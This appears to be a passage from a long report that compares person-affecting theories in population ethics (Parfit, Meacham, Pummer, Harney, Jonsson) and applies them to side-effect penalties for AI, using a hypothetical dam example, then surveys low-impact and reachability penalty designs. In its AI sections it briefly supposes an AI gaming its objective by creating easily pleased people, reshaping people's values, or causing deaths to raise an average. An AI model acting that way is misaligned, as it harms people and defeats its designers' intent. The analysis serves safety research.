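If the Wide Principle is read as a claim about summed benefits, it ranks outcomes exactly as the total principle does, by adding up welfare, and so leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In the second half of his essay, Parfit tries to prevent this with the **Wide Dual Principle**, which holds that an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total of benefits, and in another way better if it benefits each person more.

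The two considerations often agree, or one of them breaks a tie. One person at level 100 is better than ten other people at level 10, because the total is the same but each person benefits more. Twice as many people at level 100 would be better still. Parfit finds it harder to choose between N people at 100 and 2N people at 75. When the gap is very large, he thinks benefits to each person can win:

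| Outcome | People | Level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Z | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Z has 100 times the total, but each person in A benefits 1,000 times as much as each person in Z. Parfit concludes that A is better and that the Wide Dual Principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, shows that the conclusion returns if Z is made larger. In Parfit's case, A's advantage per person is ten times as great as Z's advantage in total. If Z had ten trillion people, its total would be 10,000 times A's, and its advantage in total would be ten times as great as A's advantage per person. It is hard to see why a tenfold lead would be enough for A but not for Z.

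Giving benefits to each person absolute priority would avoid this, but then one person at level 80 would be better than a million people at 79. Parfit hints at another possibility, that no increase in the total can make up for a very great loss in the quality of each life. Masny tests this by supposing that a larger population can be better only if each person benefits at least a tenth as much. A million people at level 10 would then be better than a thousand at 100, and a billion at level 1 would be better than the million. But the billion could not be better than the thousand, because each person would benefit only a hundredth as much. This is another circle, which Parfit cannot accept given his own objections to circles.

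Masny prefers to compare the two advantages directly and rank the outcome with the larger advantage higher. When everyone in an outcome has the same positive welfare, this gives the same ranking as multiplying the welfare level by the total. On this version, 2N people at 75 are better than N people at 100, but 2N people at 70 are worse. A population at level 1 needs more than a trillion people to be better than a million people at level 1,000, compared with just over a billion if only totals count. The principle still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though Masny thinks it makes the conclusion easier to accept.

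So the Dual Principle is not just a way of adding up welfare, and a penalty based on it would sometimes differ from the totals rule. Suppose an AI's plan replaces ten future people at level 8 with twenty others at level 5. Total welfare rises from 80 to 100, so the totals rule gives no penalty. Multiplying level by total gives 640 for the original ten and only 500 for the twenty, so a penalty based on Masny's version would apply. (Masny does not discuss penalties.)

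It is less clear how to apply the Dual Principle to the valley, where people's welfare is unequal if the AI builds the dam. Parfit left inequality aside and did not say when an outcome "benefits each person more" if some people gain and others lose. One answer is to use the average, which would agree with the total because both worlds have three people.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, note that Parfit never argued for a particular trade-off between the two kinds of benefit. In an unpublished draft, he suggested that worlds with different numbers of people may be less precisely comparable, so there might be no exact trade-off to find. The designer of a side-effect penalty would still have to choose one, because the penalty must be a number.

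### "Her child" as a role

Another way to reach a wide verdict is to use a description that refers to different people in different outcomes. A town's mayor can be taller this year than last year, even though nobody has grown, because the voters have elected someone new. Similarly, in Boonin's example, "Wilma's child" is worse off if Wilma conceives now than if she waits, although the phrase refers to a different child in each case. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading, and Caspar Hare used it in 2007 to explain how a choice like Wilma's can be bad for her child.

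In the valley case, this reading gives a loss of 5 to "the couple's child", whose welfare is 8 in the baseline and 3 if the AI builds the dam. With Ben's loss of 1, the penalty would be 6. But a designer would have to decide which descriptions count, and an extra child would fit a description that nobody fits in the other world. Meacham's pairing method, covered in the next section, matches people without such descriptions.

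In 1984 Parfit had already dismissed an appeal to "her child" as a "verbal trick". If "her child" means whichever child she has, the claim is not about what is good or bad for any particular person, so it needs a further principle to explain why it matters.

In *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, Johansson (2018) looks for a particular individual whom Wilma harms. Johansson calls the child Wilma has Will and the happier child she could have had Liam. Will seems the obvious candidate but, as in Parfit's comparison of Clare with Sarah, having him would have been permissible if the only alternative were to have no child.

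Molly Gardner argues that Wilma does harm Will, because he would have been healthier if he had existed without the disease. Johansson replies with a case in which a surgeon gives a blind patient normal sight. The surgeon's assistant then does extra work that sometimes, by chance, makes a patient's sight better than normal. This time it has no effect. If the patient had existed without merely normal sight, the most likely reason would be that the assistant's work had succeeded, so the patient would have seen better. Gardner's test therefore implies, absurdly, that the operation harmed the patient.

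Liam is no better a candidate, because someone who never exists cannot stand in any relation, including being harmed. Some philosophers hold that merely possible people exist, but only as non-physical things. Johansson doubts that such a thing could have any level of welfare, even zero, because it cannot feel pleasure or pain. This is another reason not to enter a 0 for Cal in the dam world.

Johansson's alternative is a compound individual, William, who has both Will and Liam as parts. William has Will's brain, and so has Will's experiences and welfare. If Wilma had waited, William would have had Liam's welfare, so her choice makes him worse off. Johansson considers three objections:

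- William's body, character and life would have been very different if Wilma had waited.
- If William exists, so do countless larger compounds of possible children, and Wilma harms them all.
- An unhappy person and a merely possible happy person also form a compound, so we would harm that compound by not creating the happy person.

The last objection matters most here because it brings back the pressure to create happy people, which many supporters of person-affecting views want to avoid. Johansson thinks this is easier to accept if there really is a victim, but does not believe that merely possible people exist and so does not endorse the proposal.

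### Happiness that permits but does not require

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) objects to role-based readings because a collection of two possible people has no point of view from which to complain. Pummer's own theory is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are better. It relies on a distinction between requiring reasons and permitting reasons. A requiring reason makes it wrong not to do something, unless other reasons defeat it. A permitting reason can make an act permissible without making it a duty. For example, you have a requiring reason to save a stranger from a falling boulder, but if you would lose your legs doing so, you have a strong enough permitting reason not to.

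Applied to new lives, the theory makes four main claims:

- The suffering in a new life gives a requiring reason not to create it.
- The happiness in a new life gives no requiring reason to create it.
- The happiness does give a permitting reason, but only to the extent that there is more of it than the alternative would contain.
- If the same person could have a happier life, there is a requiring reason to choose the happier life for them.

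If Amy's life would contain sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, her suffering counts against creating her. Without permitting reasons, it would be wrong to create almost anyone. Amy's happiness makes it permissible to create her when the only alternative is to create no one. The table shows what happens when it is also possible to create Bobby instead.

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | Creating Amy |
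|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | wrong |
| 40 years of happiness, no suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | permissible |
| 40 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | wrong |

In the first case, Amy's suffering counts against creating her, and she has no more happiness than Bobby to offset it. The third case needs another principle, which Pummer calls silencing. Bobby's extra twenty years of happiness weaken the reason his suffering gives against creating him, but nothing similar weakens the reason against creating Amy.

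The second case is the hardest to accept, since Bobby would live a much happier life. Pummer suspects that people who think it wrong to create Amy are failing to imagine a life with no pain, boredom or frustration. Someone could instead say that any life with less than fifty years of happiness falls short of an acceptable standard. Pummer answers with a case in which opening a fridge to get some watermelon also creates a person who lives for one contented day and dies peacefully. If falling short of the standard counted heavily enough, opening the fridge would be wrong.

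That is a fair reply to a strict standard, but it doesn't make the second case much easier to accept. Pummer is also much further from Parfit than their agreement on climate policy might suggest. On Pummer's view, the happiness of future people gives us no duty to prevent human extinction, though there may be other reasons to prevent it. Pummer leaves open how to handle circular cases and how to weigh benefits to existing people against reasons about new people.

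A penalty based on this theory would depend on how much happiness and how much suffering Dee's and Cal's lives would contain, but the Dam example gives only their welfare levels, 3 for Dee and 8 for Cal. If Dee would suffer more than Cal without being any happier, there is a reason against building the dam. If neither would suffer and Dee would have less happiness, the theory gives no reason to prefer Cal, and only Ben's lost land counts against the dam.

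## From 2012: pairing different people across two worlds

In 2012 Meacham proposed a theory that combines a measure of harm with a procedure for deciding who in one outcome stands in for whom in another. The procedure does not rely on roles such as "her child", and the pairing rule in the Dam example is a simplified version of it. Meacham wanted to meet Parfit's 1984 challenge to find a theory that solves the non-identity problem without implying the Repugnant Conclusion.

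### Measuring harm from the peak

The measure of harm is the **Harm Minimizing View**. It starts from all the outcomes that someone could bring about at the time of the choice, and has three steps:

1. Find each person's peak, the highest welfare that person has in any available outcome. Where a person does not exist, treat their welfare as 0.
2. For each outcome, add up how far the people who exist in it fall below their peaks. The sum is the harm of that outcome.
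3. Choose an outcome with the least harm. Any outcome that ties for least is permissible.

Meacham's first example, Weighing Losses, has the same two people in both outcomes.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 | 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| W2 | 15 | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The first person peaks at 15 and the second at 10, so W1 does less harm and is obligatory. W1 also has the higher total, 20 against 15. When the same people exist in every outcome, their peaks are the same whichever the agent picks, so the outcome with the least harm always has the greatest total.

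The two measures give different results once the population can change. Suppose the choice is between creating nobody and creating two people, one at 5 and one at −5. If both are created, the happy person is at their peak and adds no harm. The unhappy person's peak is 0, because they might not have existed, so they add 5 units of harm. Creating nobody does no harm and is therefore obligatory. The view matches Narveson's verdicts on happy and miserable children without a separate exception for misery.

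### Counterparts

Meacham then takes up Parfit's 14-year-old girl, giving a welfare of 5 to the child she could have now and 10 to the different child she could have later. The girl's own welfare is 10 either way. Each child exists in only one outcome and has their highest welfare there, so neither choice does any harm by this measure. Like the shared-only rule, the measure by itself doesn't favor waiting.

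To change this, Meacham draws on David Lewis's theory of what could have happened to people. For Lewis, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible world contains a plumber who resembles Bob in the relevant ways. That plumber is Bob's **counterpart**. What counts as relevant depends on the context. A person urging the girl to wait may treat the two children as counterparts, while a philosopher who insists that people could not have come from a different sperm and egg will not, and Lewis thought each could be right in their own context. Meacham doesn't want the rightness of the girl's choice to vary with who is discussing it, so he fixes the matching in advance. A **saturating counterpart relation** matches the people in one outcome with people in another under four conditions:

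1. Nobody has two counterparts in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who already exists at the time of the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to then. In ordinary cases this is the same person.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. Among the matchings that remain, use one that gives the outcome under assessment the least harm.

In the girl's case, the second condition matches her with herself. The third then matches the two children, since there is one in each outcome. Having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she ought to wait.

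Meacham's other main test is a choice between creating ten people at 100 and creating a much larger number at 1. Without any matching, each person is as well off as they could be, so both outcomes are permissible. With matching, ten people in the large population have counterparts at 100. Each of those ten falls short by 99, and no one else falls short, so the total harm is 990. Choosing the small population does no harm, so it is obligatory however many people the large one contains, whereas the totals rule would favour the large population once it passed 1,000.

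This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has an implication that few people who reject that conclusion want to accept. If the large population were a billion people living at 99, the harm of creating them would be only 10, but that is still more than the harm of creating ten people at 100, which is 0. The view would therefore require creating the ten people instead of the billion (this report's calculation, not Meacham's).

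Koehler (2021), in *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-affecting views and saturating counterpart relations"*, finds the fourth condition somewhat ad hoc, and has the same complaint about giving people a welfare of 0 where they don't exist. In the condition's favour, two outcomes tie if they contain different future people with exactly the same spread of welfare, because the least harmful matching pairs people who have equal welfare. It makes no difference whether the people live all at once or one after another, which is another result Parfit had asked for.

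### When an extra option changes the answer

If someone can either create nobody or create one person at 5, neither option does any harm, so both are permissible. If creating the same person at 10 is also an option, the person's peak rises to 10, so creating the person at 5 does 5 units of harm and becomes wrong. Creating nobody is still permissible.

This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle of decision theory on which a preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. One reply, which Meacham takes from Roberts, is the same as Arrhenius's, that an outcome with different alternatives is a different outcome. But if every new option makes a new outcome, the principle can never rule anything out. Meacham therefore rests his defence on Parfit's Mere-Addition Paradox, which involves three populations:

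- W1 has ten people at 10.
- W2 has ten people at 10 and ten more at 5.
- W3 has twenty people at 9.

Most people think that adding ten good lives does not make things worse, so W2 is at least as good as W1. W3 seems better than W2, because the same number of people are better off on average. But W1 seems at least as good as W3, since otherwise repeating the steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. These judgements cannot all belong to one consistent ranking. Meacham's view agrees with each of them when only two populations are available:

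| Available | Harm of W1 | Harm of W2 | Harm of W3 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 0 | 0 | – | both |
| W2 and W3 | – | 40 | 10 | W3 |
| W1 and W3 | 0 | – | 10 | W1 |
| all three | 0 | 40 | 10 | W1 |

He proves that anyone who keeps all three judgements and thinks some option is always permissible has to let the verdict depend on which options are available. He therefore counts this dependence as a strength.

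That is persuasive when the new option is one the agent ought to have considered, such as giving the same child a better life. It is much less persuasive when nobody should choose the new option. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discuss a case from Jacob Ross:

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

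If only the first two options are available, option 2 does no harm and is obligatory. Adding option 3, which is terrible for Anne, raises Bob's peak to 1,000. Option 1 then does the least harm, so the agent must leave Anne at 1 and not create Bob. Bob's shortfall counts against option 2, but the agent can avoid it only by tormenting Anne or not creating Bob.

Later theories try to disregard objections like Bob's. Roughly, Joe Horton's theory allows a person to object only if the alternative they prefer contains more total welfare and gives nobody else a reasonable objection. That makes option 2 the right choice in Ross's case. But in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley finds a similar problem in another choice. The options are Amy alone at welfare 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Horton's theory permits the first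 and third but forbids the second, although Amy is far better off in the second than in the first and Bobby has a good life.

Another of Campbell and Kaczmarek's cases is even more awkward for Meacham:

| Option | Ella | Fred | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 | 11 |

They show that Horton's theory and a similar one from Michael McDermott permit option 1, in which the only person is miserable. The harm figures for options 1 and 3 put Meacham's view in a worse position, because it *requires* option 1. (This application to Meacham is worked out here, and his matching of counterparts does not change the figures.)

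Campbell and Kaczmarek then prove that a theory has at least one of four defects if, non-identity cases aside, it always permits an option that harms nobody. It may forbid creating good lives because they could have been better, in a worse form than in Ross's case. It may permit creating miserable people when the agent could have created happy ones. It may permit unlimited harm, or it may make every option wrong in some situations.

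A side-effect penalty that compares each action only with a baseline does not depend on the other options in this way. If option 1 in Ross's case is the baseline, the pairing rule gives option 2 no penalty, whether or not the AI could have chosen option 3.

Splitting one choice into two also changes the available options. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) compares a single choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100 with two successive choices, first whether to create Amy and then whether to create Bobby. In the single choice, Meacham's view requires creating Bobby. In the two-choice case, if the agent will not create Bobby in any case, the view permits creating Amy, because the alternative is creating nobody. It then permits declining to create Bobby, because Amy already exists and is her own counterpart. The agent ends up with Amy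 alone, which the view prohibits in the single choice.

A theory could prevent this by taking earlier choices into account. Someone who had created Amy might then have to create Bobby decades later, while someone who had not created her would be free to decline. Thornley objects that what we may do should not depend on such past choices, or on whether we carry out a plan by pulling one lever or two.

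### A future with nobody in it

Meacham's own paper contains a case in which creating nobody is obligatory although every life on offer would be good.

| Outcome | Welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | nobody | 0 |
| W2 | 5 and 10 | 1 |
| W3 | 6 and 9 | 1 |

The person at 5 has a counterpart at 6, and the person at 9 has a counterpart at 10. Each populated outcome therefore contains one shortfall of 1, and only the empty outcome contains none. Meacham thinks this verdict seems odd because people consider the options two at a time. Each population would be permissible if the only alternative were the empty outcome.

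He compares it with a case in which W3 has people at 10 and 20. W2 then does 15 units of harm, and most people would agree that creating the W2 population is wrong. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because the agent in that case is still allowed to create the happier population, while the agent in the original case is not allowed to create anyone.

In a summary written for colleagues at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Koehler reports a broader version of the worry, which came from Michelle Hutchinson. Almost any happy future could have been slightly more or less equal. Each version would contain people who fall below their peaks, so bringing happy people into existence would hardly ever be permissible for someone who could prevent it.

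Meacham replied with an example in the discussion below the summary. One future has three people at 1, 2 and 3, another has three people at 2, and the third has nobody. Both populated futures contain a shortfall of 1, and he agreed that the empty one looks obligatory and that this might worry people. But he said his matching does not cause this result, since the answer doesn't change if the same three people live in both populated futures.

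He also considered a theory that matches only people who already exist. It would permit all three futures, but it would also permit parents to give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given the same child a great life without any sacrifice. The problem therefore comes from measuring each person against the best they could have had across all the options. Koehler suggests that Meacham's best response might be that real choices have only two options, doing something or not doing it. But this response would undercut Meacham's defence of the view, which depends on the choice among W1, W2 and W3 in the Mere-Addition Paradox.

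Koehler has another objection that needs only two options. Suppose world leaders could bomb all life out of existence. Six billion people would lose 20 units of wellbeing each and another billion would lose 9 each, a total harm of 129 billion. If the leaders don't bomb, 11 trillion people will live later, 1 trillion of them with a wellbeing of −1. Their misery counts as a harm of 1 trillion, while the other 10 trillion people add nothing to the harm of bombing, however happy they would be. Since 1 trillion is more than 129 billion, the view requires the bombing.

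Meacham answered that such cases bring in other concerns, including killing people without their consent and destroying species and works of art. To avoid these, he proposed a choice between creating two new planets. The first would hold 7 billion people at a welfare level of −10, and the second about 11 trillion people, most of them at 50 but about 1 trillion at −1. His view requires choosing the first planet, where everyone is miserable. He did not find this so bad, although he said his untutored reaction probably favoured the second. He also told the other commenters that he had no settled opinion about which theory is right.

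In the paper he had argued that the view does not forbid ordinary people to have children. Any choice, including not having a child, has effects that spread and may leave someone worse off than a counterpart, and there is no reason to expect more harm from having the child. This is a reasonable answer for parents, but it doesn't help with an agent that could end the human population, because an empty future has no one in it to fall below a peak.

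### Whether anyone suffers the loss

In *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, Harney (2023) criticises a family of theories that compare one person's welfare with that of a counterpart, who may be a different person. Harney mainly targets Caspar Hare's role-based reading and a theory by Ralf Bader that compares lives without regard to whose they are, but also lists Meacham's view in this family.

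One of Harney's objections is that when two populations differ in size, someone has no counterpart, so a theory that counts only comparisons with counterparts must ignore that person even if they are miserable. This objection does not apply to Meacham, who counts the misery by comparing it with 0. As Harney notes, Meacham then has to defend comparing existence with non-existence, which Parfit and McMahan avoided.

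Another objection concerns losses to particular people. Harney asks us to compare two pairs of outcomes, given here with invented figures:

| Outcome | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 5 | – | – |
| J | 5 | – | 10 | – |
| K | 10 | 5 | – | – |
| L | – | – | 10 | 5 |

Choosing J over I makes S1 worse off and nobody better off, whereas choosing L over K makes nobody worse off. Many people think this difference matters, but both pairs are ties under a theory that treats counterparts as interchangeable. Defenders of such a theory may appeal to impartiality, since it should not matter who plays which part. Harney replies that impartiality makes it irrelevant whether the victim is Sarah or Stefan, but not whether there is a victim at all.

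Meacham's second condition might seem to help, because it matches people who already exist with themselves. If S1 already exists, J does 5 units of harm. But S2 and S3 are then counterparts, so I also does 5 units of harm, and the two still tie. The pairing rule for a side-effect penalty does slightly better, because it charges only for the action. With I as the baseline, J costs 5 if S1 already exists. If S1 will be born later, the rule pairs the two people at 10 and the two at 5, and J costs nothing, although S1 loses just as much. The shared-only rule charges 5 either way. (These applications to Meacham's view and to penalties are worked out here.)

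Harney's last objection is that these theories are person-affecting in name only. In a choice between creating Happy and creating someone else, Very Happy, neither of them loses anything because of the difference in their welfare, as with Clare's two possible children. One could instead say that Happy's welfare matters in its own right, but only when Happy has a counterpart. Its importance would then depend on whether some other person could have existed, which is not really a fact about how Happy fares. Harney calls the result "pseudo person-affecting".

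Meacham partly concedes the point in advance. He allows that the relation he uses for moral comparison may differ from the one that determines what could have happened to a person, and that critics may then call his view merely "person-affecting-ish", but he thinks it would still be interesting if it solved Parfit's problems. For a designer, the name matters less than the reason for choosing the rule. In the valley, Ben loses 1, but the other 5 units of the penalty are not a loss to Dee. So anyone who prefers the pairing rule to the totals rule because it penalizes only losses to people has misunderstood it. The better argument for it is that it does not let one person's gain cancel another's shortfall.

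### Pairing by time of birth

Matching need not depend on welfare levels. Williams proposes three kinds of similarity for choices made before birth, based on biology, environment and the parents' decision. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, matches people who are born at the same time in different futures. The basic "locations" of value are the things whose welfare a theory should compare. For Jonsson, these are positions such as "the person born at time *t*", whoever that turns out to be, rather than particular people or moments.

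The argument starts from Parfit's No Difference View. Suppose one person is born at each of a series of fixed times. If the choice did not change identities, the person born at a given time would be the same in both futures. On Parfit's view, we can reason as if they were the same even when the choice does change identities.

This makes the matching more stable than Meacham's, which can change with the outcome being assessed. For example, suppose the first outcome has one future person at 10 and the second has two, at 10 and 5. When assessing the first outcome, Meacham's method can match its one person with either person in the second. When assessing the second, it must match that person with the one at 10, because a match with the one at 5 would add a harm of 5. Jonsson's method treats people born at the same time as counterparts in every comparison.

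The two methods can also give different penalties. Suppose that in the baseline one child is born in 2030 at level 8 and another in 2060 at level 3. If the AI acts, two different children are born in those years, the first at 3 and the second at 8. Meacham's method pairs the children who have equal levels, so there is no shortfall. Pairing by time matches the two children born in 2030, which gives a shortfall of 5. Dee and Cal are counterparts under either method if the couple would have them at the same time, so the valley penalty stays at 6.

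Jonsson's main interest is in futures that never end, which Meacham leaves aside. In a version of Parfit's case about using up a natural resource, each period has one person:

- Conservation: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, and so on for ever
- Depletion: 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and so on for ever

No one exists in both futures, so we can't compare them by losses to shared agents. Totals don't work either, because each future contains an infinite amount of welfare. Assigning absent people a welfare of 0 does not help, since infinitely many people would then be better off in each future than in the other. If we pair people by time of birth, the first two do better under depletion and everyone after them does worse. Jonsson concludes that conservation is better, using a principle that ignores finitely many exceptions when all the other positions are clearly better off.

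Pairing by time can conflict with what is better for particular people. In a thought experiment from Amanda Askell, a freezer holds infinitely many embryos, and each will live alone on an island for eighty years when its turn comes. Good and poor periods alternate. Because the line is endless, we can rearrange it so that one person moves from a poor period to a good one and nobody moves the other way. The new order is better for someone and worse for no one, but under pairing by time the two orders are equally good, since each period goes as well as before. Jonsson thinks the order should not matter. Someone who cares about losses to particular people could equally count this case against pairing by time.

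Jonsson assumes that people are born one at a time and that no choice can change when births happen. The paper leaves for later work cases in which people are born a second earlier in one future, or two people are born at once. An AI's actions would change birth times as well as identities, and several people are born every second worldwide, so time of birth alone would leave most pairs undecided.

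## From 2014: AI penalties, from changed states to losses of each agent

An AI that tries to raise average human satisfaction may find it easier to create easily satisfied humans than to satisfy existing ones. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first released in 2014) deals with this by fixing the list of people who count as of the present. Researchers mostly based early side-effect penalties on the state of the world rather than on a list of people. They needed a list again once they started to measure the losses of particular agents.

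### A list of people fixed at the present

Hibbard's AI maximises a single overall score and has no baseline, so the design is not a side-effect penalty. One system observes people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. A second system then acts. To judge a possible future, it has the model of each person on its list explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. It then averages the ratings, adjusted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

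The simulated people judge the future by the values they hold now, because otherwise the AI could alter people until anything pleased them. The list contains only the humans who exist now, so that the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

In the valley, the list would contain Ann and Ben but neither Cal nor Dee. This differs slightly from the shared-only rule because Ann and Ben can rate a future lower for any reason, including how hard a child's life is in it. The design protects Dee, and everyone born in later centuries, only as far as people alive now care about their welfare.

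Hibbard does not want the list to stay fixed, and suggests that its current members could decide by consensus whom to add. The additions might include new kinds of beings as well as ordinary children. The update is built into the design, so the AI doesn't choose it as a way to raise its score. Dee could join the list once she was born, but Cal would never be on it if the AI built the dam.

Hibbard keeps people who die on the list with a rating of 0. If the AI dropped them from its calculation, it could raise the average by causing the deaths of people who gave low ratings. Unlike the zero-for-absent rule, this rule applies only to people who are already on the list, so Cal gets no 0. Because 0 is also the lowest rating anyone can give, no life can count as worse than death.

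### New agents as changed states

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) try to keep a powerful AI safe without working out what people value. Their AI maximises its task score minus a weighted penalty, R, for impact. The baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

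They describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables, which need not matter morally themselves.

A variable may concern something that doesn't exist in every world. For the stock exchange, Armstrong and Levinstein propose using the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but either would still be a reading. One could treat people the same way, for example by recording the number of residents in the valley or the latest name in its register of births. The number is 3 with or without the dam, so it would miss the change from Cal to Dee. The name would capture that change, but it would differ just as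 much if Dee's life were better than Cal's.

Another of their measures is how hard it would be to tell, decades later, whether the AI had been turned on. They compare this to someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record, and so probably had very little impact. The measure is reasonable if impact means influence on later events, but it would add no penalty if an AI caused someone to live a short, miserable life that left no trace.

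Krakovna and colleagues also compare states. Their measure, called relative reachability, covers every possible state of the world and checks how much harder it has become for the AI to bring that state about:

**d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)**

S is the set of states, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, which is 0 if the AI can't get from x to s and 1 if it is already in s.

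To apply this to the valley, suppose there are twenty possible states, ten with Cal and ten with Dee. Once one of the children has been born, the AI can easily reach all ten states with that child and none of the others. Building the dam then loses ten states and gains ten. The formula ignores gains, so the deviation is 10/20, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if Dee had the better life. This works like the zero-for-absent rule applied to states, since each lost state counts in full and no new state makes up for it. (Neither this example nor the births register comes from the published papers.)

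Adding everything up has the opposite fault. Krakovna and colleagues consider a penalty for any fall in the AI's "empowerment", a measure of its control over its surroundings. If the AI replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, it might lose some possible states and gain as many others. Its empowerment could stay the same, in which case the swap would incur no penalty.

They suggest giving more weight to the states that people value more. If the weights were based on welfare, the AI would lose more by giving up states in which Cal is happy, but an even happier Dee would still not offset that loss.

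Lindner and colleagues show why it matters whether a change is good or bad. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce only harmless waste. Similarly, a penalty for changing who is born would favour the plan that changed the fewest births, even if the children affected had terrible lives.

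### Comparing probabilities

Almost any action eventually changes who is born, so a penalty for each changed identity would apply to almost everything the AI does. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem for chaotic systems in general. If the penalty has a high weight, the AI does nothing, but if designers lower the weight until the AI acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent serious harm.

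Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing what was likely before the action, not what actually happened. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and decides the result. The effect is large, but countless other small events could have swung such a close election, so they don't want to call the breakfast high-impact. Their penalty is

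**R = max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|**

where v is one complete set of readings for all the variables. Lindner and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for side-effect penalties, averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the AI. In 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it. Naiff and Goel's later rule, which counts only the impact an AI could predict, has the same aim.

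This works well for tiny disturbances. Suppose lifting a finger eventually delays a conception by a second. Any of a million children might be born, and the delay will almost certainly change which one is. But each child's probability of being born is the same with or without the delay, so the penalty is 0.

The dam is a harder case. Suppose a million children are possible without it and a different million are possible with it, with each child in a group equally likely. The penalty now depends on what the variables record and how we combine the differences. The table compares the largest single difference, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, with half the sum of all the differences, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The figures are this report's own calculations for the valley's next child.

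| Variables record | Child's welfare, without and with the dam | Largest difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| which child it is, and welfare | 8 and 3 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| which child it is, and welfare | 8 and 8 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| welfare only | 8 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| welfare only | 8 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the variables record which child it is, each calculation gives the same result for a much worse life as for an equally good one. The largest difference is tiny in both cases because each child was so unlikely, and the sum reaches its maximum in both. Recording only welfare gives the result that a wide rule should give, but the penalty would be just as large if the child's welfare rose from 3 to 8.

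Another version, by Armstrong and Levinstein, comes closer to measuring losses. It uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to include approximations of whatever humans might care about, and measures how much the AI changes the expected value of each. The dam would lower the expected value of a function for the welfare of the valley's next child by 5. It would hardly change the expected value of a function for Cal's welfare alone, because even without the dam Cal had only a one-in-a-million chance of being born. So a designer who wants a probability-based penalty to protect future people has to include functions that do not depend on who those people are.

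### Rewards based on other agents' values

Alamdari and colleagues (2021) replace states with the prospects of other agents. In the simplest version, the AI acts alone until it reaches a final state, and then other agents act in the world it leaves behind. The AI is uncertain how much reward the others can still expect, so it uses a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V).

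Until the final state, the AI receives only its task reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it reaches the final state s′, it receives an additional amount that depends on the others. The **expected-value version** is

**α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) × V(s′)**

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set how much the AI cares about its own reward and about everyone else's. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. This version rewards the AI for helping as well as for avoiding harm. To penalize only harm, the **decreases-only version** compares each value with its level in the starting state s₀ and uses the lower of the two:

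**α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))**

The **indexed version** separates the agents and gives each agent i its own caring coefficient:

**α₁r₁ + γ Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′)**

Here Vᵢⱼ is the *j*th possible value function for agent i. All three formulas are rewards. We can turn them into penalties by measuring how much the added term falls when the AI acts instead of doing nothing.

The first two versions differ in a small example. Several agents start from different places, and each wants to play with a doll and leave it for the next. An agent loses 1 for every step it takes. With the expected-value version, the AI moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the decreases-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would mean a longer walk for one agent. A third version, which counts only the lowest of the possible values, makes the AI put the doll where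 the longest walk any agent faces is as short as possible.

### The Craft-World experiments

The main experiments use a small grid based on the video game Minecraft. Two agents each need to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and a key to the factory. There is only one key, so if the first agent leaves with it, the second can't make a box. Each step loses 1 point, and the first agent can give up an extra 12 points to leave wood at the factory for the second.

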